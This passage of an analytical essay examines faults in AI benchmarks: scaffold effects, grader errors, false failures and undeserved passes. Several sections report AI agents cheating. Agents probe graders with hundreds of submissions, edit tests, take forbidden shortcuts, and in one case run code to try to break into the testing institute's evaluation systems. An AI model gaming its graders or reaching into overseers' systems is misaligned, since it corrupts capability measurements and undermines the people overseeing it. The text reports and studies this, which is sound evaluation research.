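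The best evidence on how people discover such faults is Zhao and colleagues' study of 57 open-source evaluation harnesses. They chose active projects with at least 500 stars on GitHub and downloaded 19,638 issues, including bug reports, feature requests and questions. Two of the researchers classified a sample of 377 by hand, and a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, classified the rest. The model agreed with the researchers about the root cause in 89 percent of the cases they used to check it. In all, 16,560 of the issues concerned running evaluations.

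The algorithmic errors described earlier made up 8.3 percent of these issues overall but 25.9 percent at the assessment stage, where they were the most common cause. Across all stages, missing features (24.3 percent), poor documentation (20.3 percent) and missing checks on data (17.2 percent) were more common.

The 8.3 percent is a share of complaints, so it doesn't show that scoring code is mostly sound. People are much more likely to complain about a harness that won't install than about a plausible but wrong score. For example, LM Eval's code for BBQ, a test of social bias, relied on the "unknown" answers being in fixed positions, and it silently misclassified more than 8,000 answers on a dataset that arranged them differently. COMET, which scores translations, let users select a mathematical function, but two of its model types kept using a different one.

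Suppose a harness has 100 obvious faults and 100 silent ones, and users report half of the obvious ones but only 5 percent of the silent ones. The issue tracker would show 50 obvious faults and five silent ones, so silent faults would make up 9 percent of the reports but half of the actual faults. These reporting rates are invented, but Zhao and colleagues give a reason to expect a bias in this direction. Only 22.8 percent of the harnesses can estimate a score's uncertainty, and only 8.8 percent can warn users when a score drops between runs. Without such features, the researchers argue, some defects never reach an issue tracker. The issue counts also don't distinguish a trivial fault from one that ruins a benchmark, so they don't measure how much damage scoring errors do.

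The reply to this objection is that every average is made up of individual verdicts, which people can check. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five identical runs of one model on 32 test scenarios. The overall quality index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but the results of 16 scenarios varied between runs. Of the rest, 15 passed formal verification every time and one failed every time. An engineer looking for a broken test could start with the scenario that always failed, although it may just be too hard for the model.

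Testers can also replay a grader's verdict. If they regrade the same transcript with a corrected grader, the model's randomness no longer matters, and even a fault that affects a single task becomes visible. Chen corrected the τ-bench scores this way. According to Chen, Gao and Zhou audited 300 completed records from a later version of the benchmark and found 24 cases where the reward did not match the recorded actions. But users of τ²-bench have reported tools whose answers depend on the time, so a replayed conversation may not match the original.

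Replay is much less useful for faults in the scaffold or environment. If a tool returned a garbled message at the third step, everything the model did afterwards may have depended on it. The transcript can't show what the model would have done with a correct message, so testers have to run the model again and compare averages. The objection therefore applies to these faults but mostly not to faults in the grader. It also makes fuzzing look more orderly than it is, since most of the harness violations that Sheng and colleagues found on OSS-Fuzz had caused no false crash to replay.

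### An agent always depends on its scaffold

A library's contract applies to every caller, so once an engineer has established that a fuzz harness obeys it, the harness can be ruled out as the cause of a crash. An agent's score can't be separated from the scaffold in the same way, because the scaffold determines what the model sees, which tools it has and when it must stop. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports published SWE-bench scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranging from 33.6 percent with one scaffold to 53.6 percent with another, and neither score is obviously wrong.

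*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) explains how a scaffold can hide or reveal differences between models. In its most automated set-up, the scaffold takes every important step and the model fills in templates, so all the models look alike. In its least automated set-up, the model does everything and differences appear. But a weak model may fail because it made a bad decision or couldn't copy out its records correctly, and the score doesn't distinguish the two. The paper concludes that a score reported without its level of scaffolding is "not interpretable". In *Terminal-Bench*, the research organisation Epoch AI accordingly reports results for each combination of model and agent program.

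*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which calls the scaffold a harness, is the largest direct test. It combined four models with four scaffolds on six benchmarks and gave each pairing four attempts at every task. (Two benchmarks included images, which one model could not read.) Together with two fixed reference systems and some harder test conditions, this produced 52,168 trajectories, or records of attempts.

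Besides the usual scores, they measured a valid completion rate, the share of attempts that end normally and leave something the grader can evaluate, correct or not. Averaged over the six benchmarks, the rate ranged from 59.7 percent for Kimi K2.7 with the DeepAgents scaffold to 91.7 percent for MiniMax M3 with OpenCode.

The design lets us separate the average effects of models and scaffolds from the effects of particular pairings. MiniMax validly completed an average of 74.3 percent of its attempts across the four scaffolds, OpenCode's average across three models was 88.5 percent, and the overall average was 79.0 percent. If the two effects simply added up, the figure for MiniMax with OpenCode would be 74.3 + 88.5 − 79.0 = 83.8 percent. The actual figure was 7.9 points higher, so the two did better together than expected from their separate averages.

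Scores also depended on which model was paired with which scaffold. On 45 hard SWE-bench tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview scored 36.1 percent and MiniMax 30.6 percent with Codex CLI, but with OpenCode, MiniMax scored 62.8 percent and DeepSeek 32.2 percent. On LOCA-Bench, which tests work with very long records, the scaffold accounted for 67.2 percent of the variation in average scores, the model for 9.4 percent and the pairing for 23.4 percent. Those shares describe 16 pairings on one benchmark, so they are not a general estimate.

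The results on ClawMark, a set of simulated office tasks that last several days, show how hard it is to assign blame:

| Scaffold | Kimi: valid completion | Kimi: score | MiniMax: score | Qwen: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAgents | 53.3% | 58.7 | 54.8 | 52.7 |
| OpenCode | 88.0% | 70.4 | 69.6 | 63.6 |
| Pi CLI | 99.3% | 11.9 | 62.6 | 52.6 |
| Codex CLI | 100.0% | 12.0 | 58.5 | 61.2 |

With Codex CLI, every one of Kimi's attempts ended normally, but its average score was only 12.0. Kimi scored 70.4 with OpenCode, and the other two models scored about 60 with Codex CLI, so the problem was specific to using Kimi with Codex CLI.

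Zhang and colleagues searched the transcripts for the cause of the gap. In 6.75 percent of the attempts with Codex CLI and 40.5 percent of those with Pi CLI, Kimi's reasoning described a next action but its response contained no action or text. This never happened with the other two scaffolds. The missing actions account for very little of the gap, however, because with both Codex CLI and Pi CLI the affected attempts scored less than 1.3 points below the rest. The main cause remains unknown.

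The study can attribute a difference to a change of model, a change of scaffold or a particular pairing of the two. It can't identify which part of a scaffold was responsible, because each scaffold combines its own prompts, tools and rules for managing memory. It also assumes that the benchmarks' graders are correct, so if a grader rejected good work in a format that one scaffold tends to produce, the study would count this as an effect of the scaffold. The valid completion rate doesn't show what was at fault when an attempt ended abnormally, and such an attempt is not always a failure. On the SWE-bench tasks, 25 attempts that ended abnormally had solved the problem.

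*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) is the best reply to the claim that a score means nothing apart from its scaffold. Liu and Han ran seven models in three scaffolds and, unlike most earlier researchers, also repeated runs with nothing changed. On the same 45 hard SWE-bench tasks, a rerun changed the outcome of a median of 13 percent of tasks, as did a change of scaffold, while a change of model altered 26 percent. They also compared pairs of scaffolds on four models, using a larger set of 447 tasks. In eight of the 12 comparisons, the 90 percent confidence interval excluded a difference of more than 5 points.

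The 45 tasks alone would be weak evidence, because a test that small detects a 13-point difference only about half the time. The larger set is more convincing, but it covers only three mature scaffolds and one kind of work.

Differences in valid completion help reconcile the two studies. On the 45 tasks, DeepSeek completed at least 94 percent of its attempts validly with every scaffold in Zhang's study, and its scores ranged only from 31.1 to 36.1 percent. Kimi's valid completion ranged from 25.6 to 96.1 percent, and its scores from 10.6 to 48.9 percent. Many of the large differences on these tasks therefore seem to come from models and scaffolds that could not work together reliably. But on LOCA-Bench, DeepSeek's scores ranged from 20.7 to 50.7 percent even though it completed at least 95 percent of its attempts validly with every scaffold. On tasks with very long records, the way a scaffold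 manages those records may matter even when it works reliably with the model.

Some scaffold effects look a lot like API misuse. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which one scaffold scored 19.1 percent with a minimal adapter connecting it to the benchmark and 73.4 percent with the full adapter. In their own tests, the model Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower with OpenCode than with the other two scaffolds. Its responses sometimes reached a length limit, and OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, did not prompt it to continue. This ended 34 attempts, of which 33 failed. When the limit was raised on the affected tasks, passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, which is consistent with the limit having lowered the score but not conclusive (*p* = 0.076).

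*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) supports the idea that good scaffolds lead to similar results. Its scaffold reduced miscommunication between model and environment, for instance by showing the model exactly what each edit had changed. In 61 of 66 comparisons, the models matched or exceeded their developers' published scores, within the margin of error. The published scores probably came from scaffolds the developers had tuned themselves, so the result shows agreement between careful testers but doesn't measure the models' ability without a scaffold.

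Claims about a model's habits may depend on the scaffold even when its scores do not. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three scaffolds on 50 tasks. Each model's pass rates differed by at most 8 points between scaffolds, mostly within the noise. But with OpenHands-SDK, one model ended six attempts with a plausible but wrong solution and the other ended eight that way, while neither did so with the other two scaffolds. Someone who read only the OpenHands-SDK transcripts might conclude that both models were overconfident.

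A harness can be wrong even though, as the objection says, no single score is the model's true ability. A tester can specify the model and scaffold, then check whether the adapter, tools and grader worked as intended. A broken adapter would fail that check, and so would a grader that compares the right answer with itself. A model's best score under a sound evaluation is a lower limit on what it can do, and a low score with one scaffold is weak evidence of inability.

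### A fuzzer searches for failures

A fuzzer tries millions of inputs and reports only the ones that crash. If a library has few bugs left, most of what the fuzzer reports will come from rare mistakes in the harness. A benchmark runs a short list of tasks that people have chosen, and reports successes as well as failures. It has far fewer chances to trigger an obscure fault in its harness.

In the earlier example, one input in ten million triggers the harness mistake, and a day of fuzzing would trigger it about 144 times. A benchmark with 500 tasks would have only a 0.005 percent chance of triggering a mistake that rare.

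This objection seems correct about rates. A figure such as 94 percent from fuzzing is no reason to assume that a similar share of failures on an AI benchmark is false. AI evaluations also normally use fixed lists. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, 91.2 percent of harnesses could load a fixed set of test inputs, and only 7.0 percent could sample requests from real users.

Common faults, not just rare ones, can make an evaluation harness give misleading results. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks, including instructions that demanded too much, tests that checked too little, and environments that had changed since the benchmark's release. After repairs, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points. A fuzzer that keeps trying new inputs may trigger a mistake only occasionally, whereas a defective task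 is present in every run of the benchmark.

The repairs hardly changed the order of the agents. The rank correlation between the old and new scores was 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order. A fixed list can therefore be unfair to all agents in roughly the same way, so comparisons can remain useful even when the scores are wrong. This is not guaranteed, since repairing Chen's harness changed which agent came first.

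AI evaluation also involves some searching and selection. Simulated customers produce new inputs in every run. An agent may try many actions and find a weakness in its grader. As models improve, broken tasks make up a larger share of the remaining failures. People also select which results to publish. If a developer runs an agent ten times and publishes the best score, that score will be about 2.3 points too high on average, assuming the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

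A fixed list is also easier to audit, because a team can read all 89 tasks and check every test, which nobody could do with a billion fuzzer inputs. The 28 defective tasks are evidence that benchmark developers had not checked thoroughly enough, but they also show that an audit can find and repair such defects.

### Nobody can reject a failure on the model's behalf

When a fuzzing team reports a crash, the library's maintainers can reply that the caller broke the rules or that the behaviour is intended. Their answer counts because they define the library's contract. A model has no such contract, and evaluators normally count its failed attempt in the score without asking anyone whether the failure was fair. The model's developer can object, but it benefits from a higher score and has no authority over what the task was supposed to mean.

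Benchmark maintainers can fill part of this role, because the disputed contract usually belongs to the task, not the model. Buchanan and colleagues released their repairs as Terminal-Bench 2.1. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, the maintainers repaired more tasks, removed those that had become too easy, and ran the tasks with generous computing resources to find limits that would not affect the results. Version 4.0 produces fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0. Most of the remaining errors are model refusals and responses that exceed the length limit.

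A model that refuses a task has not completed it, but the refusal doesn't show that it lacks the ability. Someone has to decide whether to count the refusal as a failure, and the answer depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. The libvpx maintainers similarly had to decide whether running out of memory on an enormous picture was a bug.

Benchmark maintainers are less independent than library maintainers in that they often judge their own tasks and graders, while library maintainers usually judge a harness that someone else wrote. They may also hesitate to correct a fault because old and new scores would no longer be comparable. Chen describes a proposed repair to τ-bench that preserves the agent's database during grading. The repair is off by default, so anyone unaware of the problem would keep the old behaviour. Even when switched on, it does not restore the record of the agent's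 actions.

Sometimes the benchmark contains two conflicting standards. Im cites a study of τ²-bench's airline tasks in which 8 to 17 percent of the agent's database-changing calls violated the airline's policy, although the final database matched the stored answer. The grader would accept these attempts even though an airline might not. Im used human labels to judge the evaluators, which helps if the labellers have a clear rule for choosing between the policy and the stored answer.

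Maintainers are less dependable judges of fuzzing reports than the objection requires. Many of those Sheng and colleagues contacted never replied, and projects disagree about null pointers. Benchmark maintainers could publish the kind of record Lyu and colleagues proposed for libraries, listing which answers they accept, how they treat refusals and which standard takes priority when two conflict. Someone who finds a suspicious failure could then check it against a published rule, even if the model's developer and the benchmark's maintainers disagree about the result.

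## The case that undeserved passes are the larger problem

A fuzz harness that misuses a library makes good code look bad. A grader can make the opposite mistake and credit work that nobody did, as Chen's τ-bench harness did when it passed an agent for saying goodbye. Perhaps false alarms are the wrong lesson to take from fuzzing, and people who test AI should worry first about false passes. A developer whose model fails unexpectedly has good reason to look for a broken test, but a false pass raises the score, so nobody has a reason to look. A capable agent may also find the grader's fault and exploit it.

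Researchers have measured the parts of this argument separately, so the argument as a whole is an inference from their work. Fuzzing has a similar problem, since many of the faulty harnesses that Sheng and colleagues found on OSS-Fuzz hid bugs rather than raising false alarms. Unlike a library being fuzzed, though, an AI agent sometimes searches its harness for weaknesses.

### Accidental and exploited passes

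Some false passes need no effort from the agent. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one from WildClawBench, a benchmark of long, realistic tasks. The agent had to summarise a chapter of a book, but it read the chapter and stopped without writing anything. The harness's own check marked the empty submission invalid, but the harness still gave it full marks.

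In other cases the agent searches for faults in the grader. EdgeBench, another benchmark, reports an agent that made more than 400 submissions and used the error feedback to work out the hidden answers. Such an agent changes its submission and keeps the change if the score improves, much as a fuzzer keeps an input that reaches new code. If each submission independently had a 1 percent chance of finding a fault, the chance of finding at least one in 400 submissions would be 1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 98 percent. A real agent learns from each reply, so it may need fewer submissions.

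This weakens one of the objections to the comparison with fuzzing. Even if a benchmark's tasks are a short, fixed list, the grader's input is whatever the agent submits, which nobody chose in advance. The outcome is also harder to notice than a fuzzer's, because the search ends in a higher score instead of a crash report.

### An audit of 15 benchmarks

Reading a hidden file doesn't by itself make a pass undeserved. The agent may ignore what it read, or copy it and get no credit. Shao and colleagues therefore look for three things in a transcript:

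1. **Exposure.** The benchmark left a shortcut within reach, such as a published solution.
2. **Use.** The agent took the shortcut.
3. **Credit.** The grader rewarded the result, so the score overstates the ability that the benchmark claims to measure.

An accidental pass like the empty summary can skip the second step. Where they have a fair comparison, Shao and colleagues also calculate a score gap,

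*G* = *S*(exploit) − *S*(intended),

where the first term is the score with the shortcut and the second is the score on the same task without it.

They had such a comparison in five cases, and *G* ranged from 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 1.00 comes from the empty summary. Two of the others come from EdgeBench, and one comes from a test that Shao and colleagues built to demonstrate a fault, so the range shows how bad the distortion can be, but not how bad it usually is. The 0.447 comes from Frontier Science, OpenAI's benchmark of scientific research tasks, where runs that closely matched the paper behind a task averaged 0.850 and the remaining runs averaged 0.403. This seems to compare two groups of runs, not the same runs with the paper blocked, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

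They audited 2,385 transcripts in total and found a problem in 67.0 percent of those from Frontier Science and 66.7 percent of those from AutoLab, a benchmark of research and engineering tasks. No other benchmark exceeded 21.7 percent.

The Frontier Science figure is a share of passes. Two models made 960 attempts, of which 494 passed. The judge flagged 331 of those passes, or 34 percent of all attempts. The AutoLab figure is the share of tasks with a shortcut, whether or not the agent took it. On two of the 24 affected tasks that Shao and colleagues describe in detail, a database operation and a sorting program, the agent ignored the shortcut and did the work.

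The whole sample is not representative either. Frontier Science supplied 331 of the 431 flagged transcripts, and without it the rate falls to 100 in 1,891, or about 5 percent. For five of the benchmarks, Shao and colleagues audited transcripts that already looked suspicious, and they warn that the rates for those benchmarks don't estimate how common the problem is.

They also sorted 352 misleading passes by the source of the shortcut, using only audits that had traced every pass fully.

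| Source of the shortcut | Misleading passes |
|---|---|
| A public answer or a well-known solution | 303 |
| Files or settings the agent should not have seen | 36 |
| Predictable patterns in how the task was generated | 7 |
| Faults in the scoring or timing | 6 |
| Feedback that gave away the answer | 0 |

Only six of the 352, or 1.7 percent, came from the scoring code or the procedure around it. Most of the rest came from answers that the agent could look up. The grader properly marked those answers as correct, but the agent should not have had access to them. This evidence is a reason to worry about undeserved passes, but it gives less support to the idea that broken graders cause most of them.

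A language model, GPT-5.5, judged the transcripts and had to cite specific lines as evidence. Shao and colleagues checked the citations against the records. They also compared the model's verdicts with human labels on 53 Frontier Science transcripts. It caught 29 of 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged two of 12 honest ones. The other three were answers from memory, which it correctly did not flag. Its verdicts of copying were therefore right 94 percent of the time, but it missed about a quarter of the copied solutions.

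Twelve honest transcripts are too few to establish a false-alarm rate. The rate must have been much lower on five other tests, where the judge flagged none of the 820 transcripts. Those results are less reassuring about subtle faults, because a filter first selects the extracts that the judge examines, and it may select nothing from an exploit that looks like ordinary code. Shao and colleagues rate the less common shortcuts as the hardest to detect.

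### Ten benchmarks and a checklist

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) applied a checklist to ten popular benchmarks. The checklist is built around two requirements. An agent should be able to complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested, and the grader should pass an attempt if and only if the agent completed the task. Seven benchmarks violated the first requirement, seven violated the second, and all ten had weaknesses in reporting results.

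Zhu and colleagues then ran experiments to measure the errors. They describe most of the results as overestimates of performance, but the numbers measure different things:

| Benchmark | Fault | Size | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | Changing nothing passes some tasks | 38% | Score of an agent that does nothing |
| τ-bench, airline | Extra text never counts against a reply | 40% | Score of an agent that outputs all the data |
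| SWE-Lancer | The agent can alter the tests | 100% | Score of an agent built to exploit this |
| KernelBench | Test inputs are too uniform | +31 points | Error on programs already generated |
| WebArena | Lenient matching and an unchecked model judge | +1.4 to 5.2 points | Overestimate of performance |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed after release | −28 points | Error for one leading agent |

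In 38 percent of τ-bench's airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, so the right outcome is an unchanged database. An agent that does nothing passes all of these tasks, and it outscored an agent based on GPT-4o, which got 35 percent. But a good agent also leaves the database unchanged, after reading the policy and refusing the request, and it deserves those passes. This fault could therefore inflate a real agent's score by at most 38 percentage points. Likewise, the 100 percent score on SWE-Lancer proves that the fault exists, but doesn't show that any agent on a leaderboard used it.

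The KernelBench figure is stronger evidence because it concerns real output. Zhu and colleagues retested programs an earlier team had generated, using additional test cases they had checked by hand. They found that the original tests had overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

OSWorld is the exception in the table. Thirteen of its 46 Chrome tasks had stopped working, so it understated an agent's performance.

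### Planted faults in GPU programs

KernelBench tests how well a model writes GPU kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor. Its grader runs each kernel on five random inputs and compares the outputs with those of a reference program. Du, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Checker*, used mutation testing to measure how many mistakes this check misses. They took correct kernels for 188 KernelBench problems and applied 124 rules that each introduce a small mistake, such as changing a plus to a minus, skipping the last row of a table, or storing a number with too few digits. This produced 10,303 faulty versions.

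Some of the altered kernels would not compile, and others behaved exactly like the original, so Du and colleagues counted a fault only if they could find a valid input on which the altered kernel failed. KernelBench's own check missed 1,248 of the 7,384 faults that met this standard, or 16.9 percent.

The rate depended heavily on the kind of fault. The check missed 8.7 percent of arithmetic mistakes, 22.9 percent of mistakes at the edges of the data, and 78.6 percent of mistakes in numerical precision. The tolerance explains many of the precision misses. Computers round decimal numbers, so two correct kernels can differ slightly, and the grader accepts an output *ŷ* in place of the reference *y* if

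|*y* − *ŷ*| ≤ 0.01 + 0.01|*y*|.

One problem applies softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The list has 393,216 numbers, so the average share is about 0.0000025. The tolerance is about 4,000 times larger, so a kernel that returned only zeros would pass.

More random inputs of the same kind would not solve the problem, because they all lie between 0 and 1 and a kernel that mishandles negative numbers would always pass. Harsher inputs can remove false passes, but they can also make correct kernels fail. When Du and colleagues rebuilt a published fuzzing method that uses very large numbers, rounding differences made it reject correct kernels 107 times. Inputs chosen to expose particular faults worked better. Two per problem caught 98.0 percent of the planted faults, or 94.8 percent when Du and colleagues chose the inputs using half of the faults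 and tested them on the other half.

The 16.9 percent is the share of planted faults that were missed, not the share of accepted kernels that were faulty, and it depends on the mix of faults. Almost half of them were arithmetic mistakes. If all six families of fault had counted equally, the miss rate would have been about 28 percent. To see whether the planted faults resemble real ones, Du and colleagues had a model write optimised kernels for 60 problems. Of the three that were wrong, one didn't compile and the other two had faults of kinds already on the list, which is encouraging but very little evidence.

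Such misses matter more when developers train models on the same checks. KernelBench-style verdicts serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. If a faulty kernel passes, training may reinforce the fault, even if no model tried to deceive the grader.

### Official findings on cheating

Government testers have searched their own records for passes that models got by cheating. In 2025, Hamin and Edelman, of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), defined cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how its designers implemented it, in a way that undermines the measurement. According to CAISI's *Background*, the definition depends on the evaluator's intent, so a model can cheat without knowing that it is breaking a rule.

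Hamin and Edelman distinguish solution contamination, in which a model finds the answer, from grader gaming, in which it satisfies the scoring code without doing the task. On Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, they found successful cheating through contamination in at least 0.3 percent of all attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, also public, the figures were at least 0.1 percent for contamination and 0.2 percent for grader gaming. The rate was at least 4.8 percent on an internal version of CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on known software vulnerabilities, where models crashed the target by overloading it instead of using the intended vulnerability.

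People confirmed each of these successes. CAISI reports that failed attempts were much more common. For example, some models edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, but the edits had no effect because the harness restores the original tests before grading.

Every model that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested for cheating tried to cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts an action as cheating if it breaks a task's rules or falls outside its scope, whether or not it succeeds. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 percent of cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Such rates don't show how much cheating inflated scores, because AISI's staff read the transcripts before publishing and know of no successful cheating in the published results.

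In one test, AISI accidentally introduced a harness fault that made the task impossible to solve. The model then ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. Someone who saw only the failed score would have missed both the impossible task and the attempted intrusion.

AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less often. However, CAISI cites an experiment with deliberately impossible tasks in which more capable models generally cheated more. The difference may come from the tasks, since cheating is the only way to pass an impossible one. Even if more capable models don't try to cheat more often, they might succeed at it more often.

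### How the count changes the rate

Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) found a much higher rate in *Every Model Cheats*. They gave 22 models the same 23 Cybench challenges and looked for cheating with a model judge, a pattern search and human review. When the models had no instruction against cheating, 78 of their 210 passes (37.1 percent) involved it.

CAISI's 0.3 percent is a share of all attempts. On that basis the new figure is 78 out of 506, or 15.4 percent, which is closer to CAISI's but still far higher. Kouremetis and colleagues also tested newer models, gave them web-search tools, and counted any pass that contained a cheating attempt, even if the cheating hadn't produced the answer. Shao's test, which requires use and credit, would probably have excluded some of these passes.

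The same experiment suggests that many cheated passes were within the models' ability. Kouremetis and colleagues repeated it with a prompt that listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. Only 11 passes now involved cheating, and the number of clean passes rose from 132 to 174. As shares of the 506 attempts:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| All passes, no instruction | 41.5% |
| Clean passes, no instruction | 26.1% |
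| Clean passes, strict instruction | 34.4% |

Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the 15-point difference between the first two rows entirely to cheating. But if the models could solve 34.4 percent honestly, the original score was only about 7 points too high. That estimate assumes that the strict prompt changed only whether the models cheated, and that the reviewers caught nearly all the cheating. Even if the estimate is off, cheating on a task is poor evidence that a model couldn't have solved it honestly.

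METR (2026) met the same difficulty with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. The model exploited faults in the test environment or used forbidden strategies more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. The estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheated attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
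|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. The reviewers had found the undeserved passes but still couldn't tell what the model would have scored in an honest run. Regrading repaired Chen's τ-bench results, but it can't help when an agent took a shortcut, because there is no honest attempt to grade. The only remedy is to close the shortcut and run the model again.

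### Which mistake distorts scores more

People often investigate failures and ignore passes, but some passes do raise suspicion. A researcher examined CORE-Bench's grader after Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42 percent, whereas LM Eval's nearly perfect summarisation scores stood until a user happened to compare them with published results. However, Zhu and colleagues discovered a fault in CVE-Bench because agents kept passing one kind of attack, and fixing it lowered success rates by 10 percent. Evaluators now routinely search for cheating. The undeserved passes they are most likely to miss are modest ones on tasks where success is plausible.

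If developers mainly investigate disappointing scores, the known faults will include too many false failures. Studies of cheating have the opposite bias, because researchers look for inflated scores and rarely check the failures. These studies show that undeserved passes are common on some benchmarks, but they can't show that undeserved passes outnumber false failures.

In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) reran the graders of a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam on saved outputs and found both wrong passes and wrong failures. They also tested whether each pass came from traceable work, whether the agent had reported its result honestly, and whether the result held up over five runs. Only 19 of 84 recorded passes cleared all four tests. The other 65 were not necessarily undeserved, because a pass also fails if its grader can't run offline or if the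 agent succeeds only some of the time. On Terminal-Bench, 42.2 percent of 180 passes cleared all four tests, and unstable results were the main reason the others failed.

Which mistake matters more also depends on how hard the benchmark is. In the earlier formula for the reported score, false passes add (1 − *p*)*g* and false failures subtract *pf*, where *p* is the share of correct attempts. Suppose that the grader wrongly rejects 5 percent of those (*f*) and wrongly accepts 5 percent of the rest (*g*):

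| Correct attempts | Added by false passes | Lost to false failures | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 points | 0.5 points | 14% |
| 50% | 2.5 points | 2.5 points | 50% |
| 90% | 0.5 points | 4.5 points | 86% |

With the same grader, false passes outnumber false failures when a model can do few of the tasks, and the reverse is true when it can do most of them. The case for worrying about undeserved passes is therefore strongest for new, difficult benchmarks, including those that testers use to check whether a model has just acquired a dangerous ability. The case is even stronger when an agent searches for faults, because its search raises *g* without changing *f*.

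## How many failures in capability tests are the grader's fault

A failure in a capability test is good evidence that a model can't do the task only if the task and the grader were sound. Published estimates of the share of failures caused by a faulty task or grader run from 6 percent to 97 percent. That range is wide enough for people to find support for the view that harness faults hide much of what models can do, or for the view that undeserved passes are the bigger worry. Much of the spread comes from differences in how capable the tested models were and how the auditors chose which failures to examine. Most auditors also count failures on tasks that nobody could have passed, so their figures cover a little more than correct work that a grader rejected.

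### Why the share rises as models improve

In the earlier notation, a share *p* of attempts is correct, and the grader rejects a share *f* of those and accepts a share *g* of the rest. It fails a share *pf* of all attempts wrongly and a share (1 − *p*)(1 − *g*) rightly, so

share of failures that are false = *pf* / (*pf* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *g*)).

The formula is an inference from these definitions, and the numbers in the next table are invented to illustrate it. Suppose the grader rejects 5 percent of correct attempts and never accepts a wrong one:

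| Correct attempts | False failures, as a share of all attempts | Genuine failures, as a share of all attempts | Share of failures that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 90% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 50% | 4.8% |
| 80% | 4.0% | 20% | 16.7% |
| 95% | 4.75% | 5% | 48.7% |

The grader is equally accurate in every row. Only the number of genuine failures changes, and it falls as the model improves, much as the number of real bugs left in a library falls after heavy fuzzing.

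A benchmark of physics research had a low rate of false failures. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) collected 56 tasks that 42 physicists based on their own research. Each agent produces numerical results, which test scripts check, and a paper, which a reviewing agent grades. GPT-6 Astra passed 25 of its 168 attempts. The physicists who wrote the tasks then read the transcripts and explained each failure, and a second team checked their explanations. They concluded that nine of the 143 failures, or 6 percent, were false.

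However, if all 25 passes were deserved, 34 attempts were correct and the grader rejected nine of them, or 26 percent. False failures were a small share of the total only because the model was usually wrong. The count of nine also seems about right. You et al. repaired the faulty tasks and reran or regraded the affected attempts, which gave a score of 19.6 percent, close to the 20.2 percent they had calculated by hand.

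A grader's value of *f* depends on how a model writes its answers. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tested mathematics graders on correct answers rewritten in forms certain to be equivalent. One grader rejected 4.4 percent of the answers with altered spacing and 35.1 percent of those with square roots. Another rejected 37.2 percent of the answers with altered spacing and 0.2 percent of those with square roots. Two equally able models could therefore get different scores if they format their answers differently.

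### CORE-Bench: a new scaffold and corrected grading

Claude Opus 4.5's rise from 42 to 95 percent on CORE-Bench combined a change of scaffold with repairs to the grading. The benchmark's developers separated the two in a December 2025 post, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*:

| Change | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code replaces the original scaffold | 42% | 78% | 36 points |
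| Corrected grading | 78% | 95% | 17 points |

About a third of the rise therefore came from grading. The developers had run each task three times by hand and accepted any answer inside a 95 percent prediction interval, the range where a fourth run should fall. For three runs with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the usual interval is

*m* ± 4.3*s*√(1 + 1/3).

If the three runs agree exactly, *s* is zero and the interval shrinks to a single number, so the grader rejects an answer that differs only by rounding. The developers regraded eight tasks as correct, including those with ambiguous instructions, and removed a ninth because its dataset was no longer online.

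Only two genuine failures remained, so the benchmark had caused about four-fifths of the agent's failures with Claude Code. Yet the grader had rejected only about 18 percent of the correct work (17 points out of 95), less than the 26 percent in *FrontierPhysics*. The share of failures that were false was much higher because the agent made few mistakes of its own.

The developers say these grading errors were much less apparent when the benchmark was new and the best agents scored about 20 percent. By the formula, a grader that rejected 18 percent of correct attempts would then have caused about 5 percent of the failures. The real figure may have been even lower, because *f* can also grow as models improve. Opus 4.5 often solved a task by a correct method that the developers hadn't expected and the grader rejected.

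The 17 points apply only to Claude Code. The agent produced fewer correct answers with the original scaffold, so the grader had fewer to reject, and the same corrections would probably have raised the score less.

### OpenAI's two audits of SWE-bench

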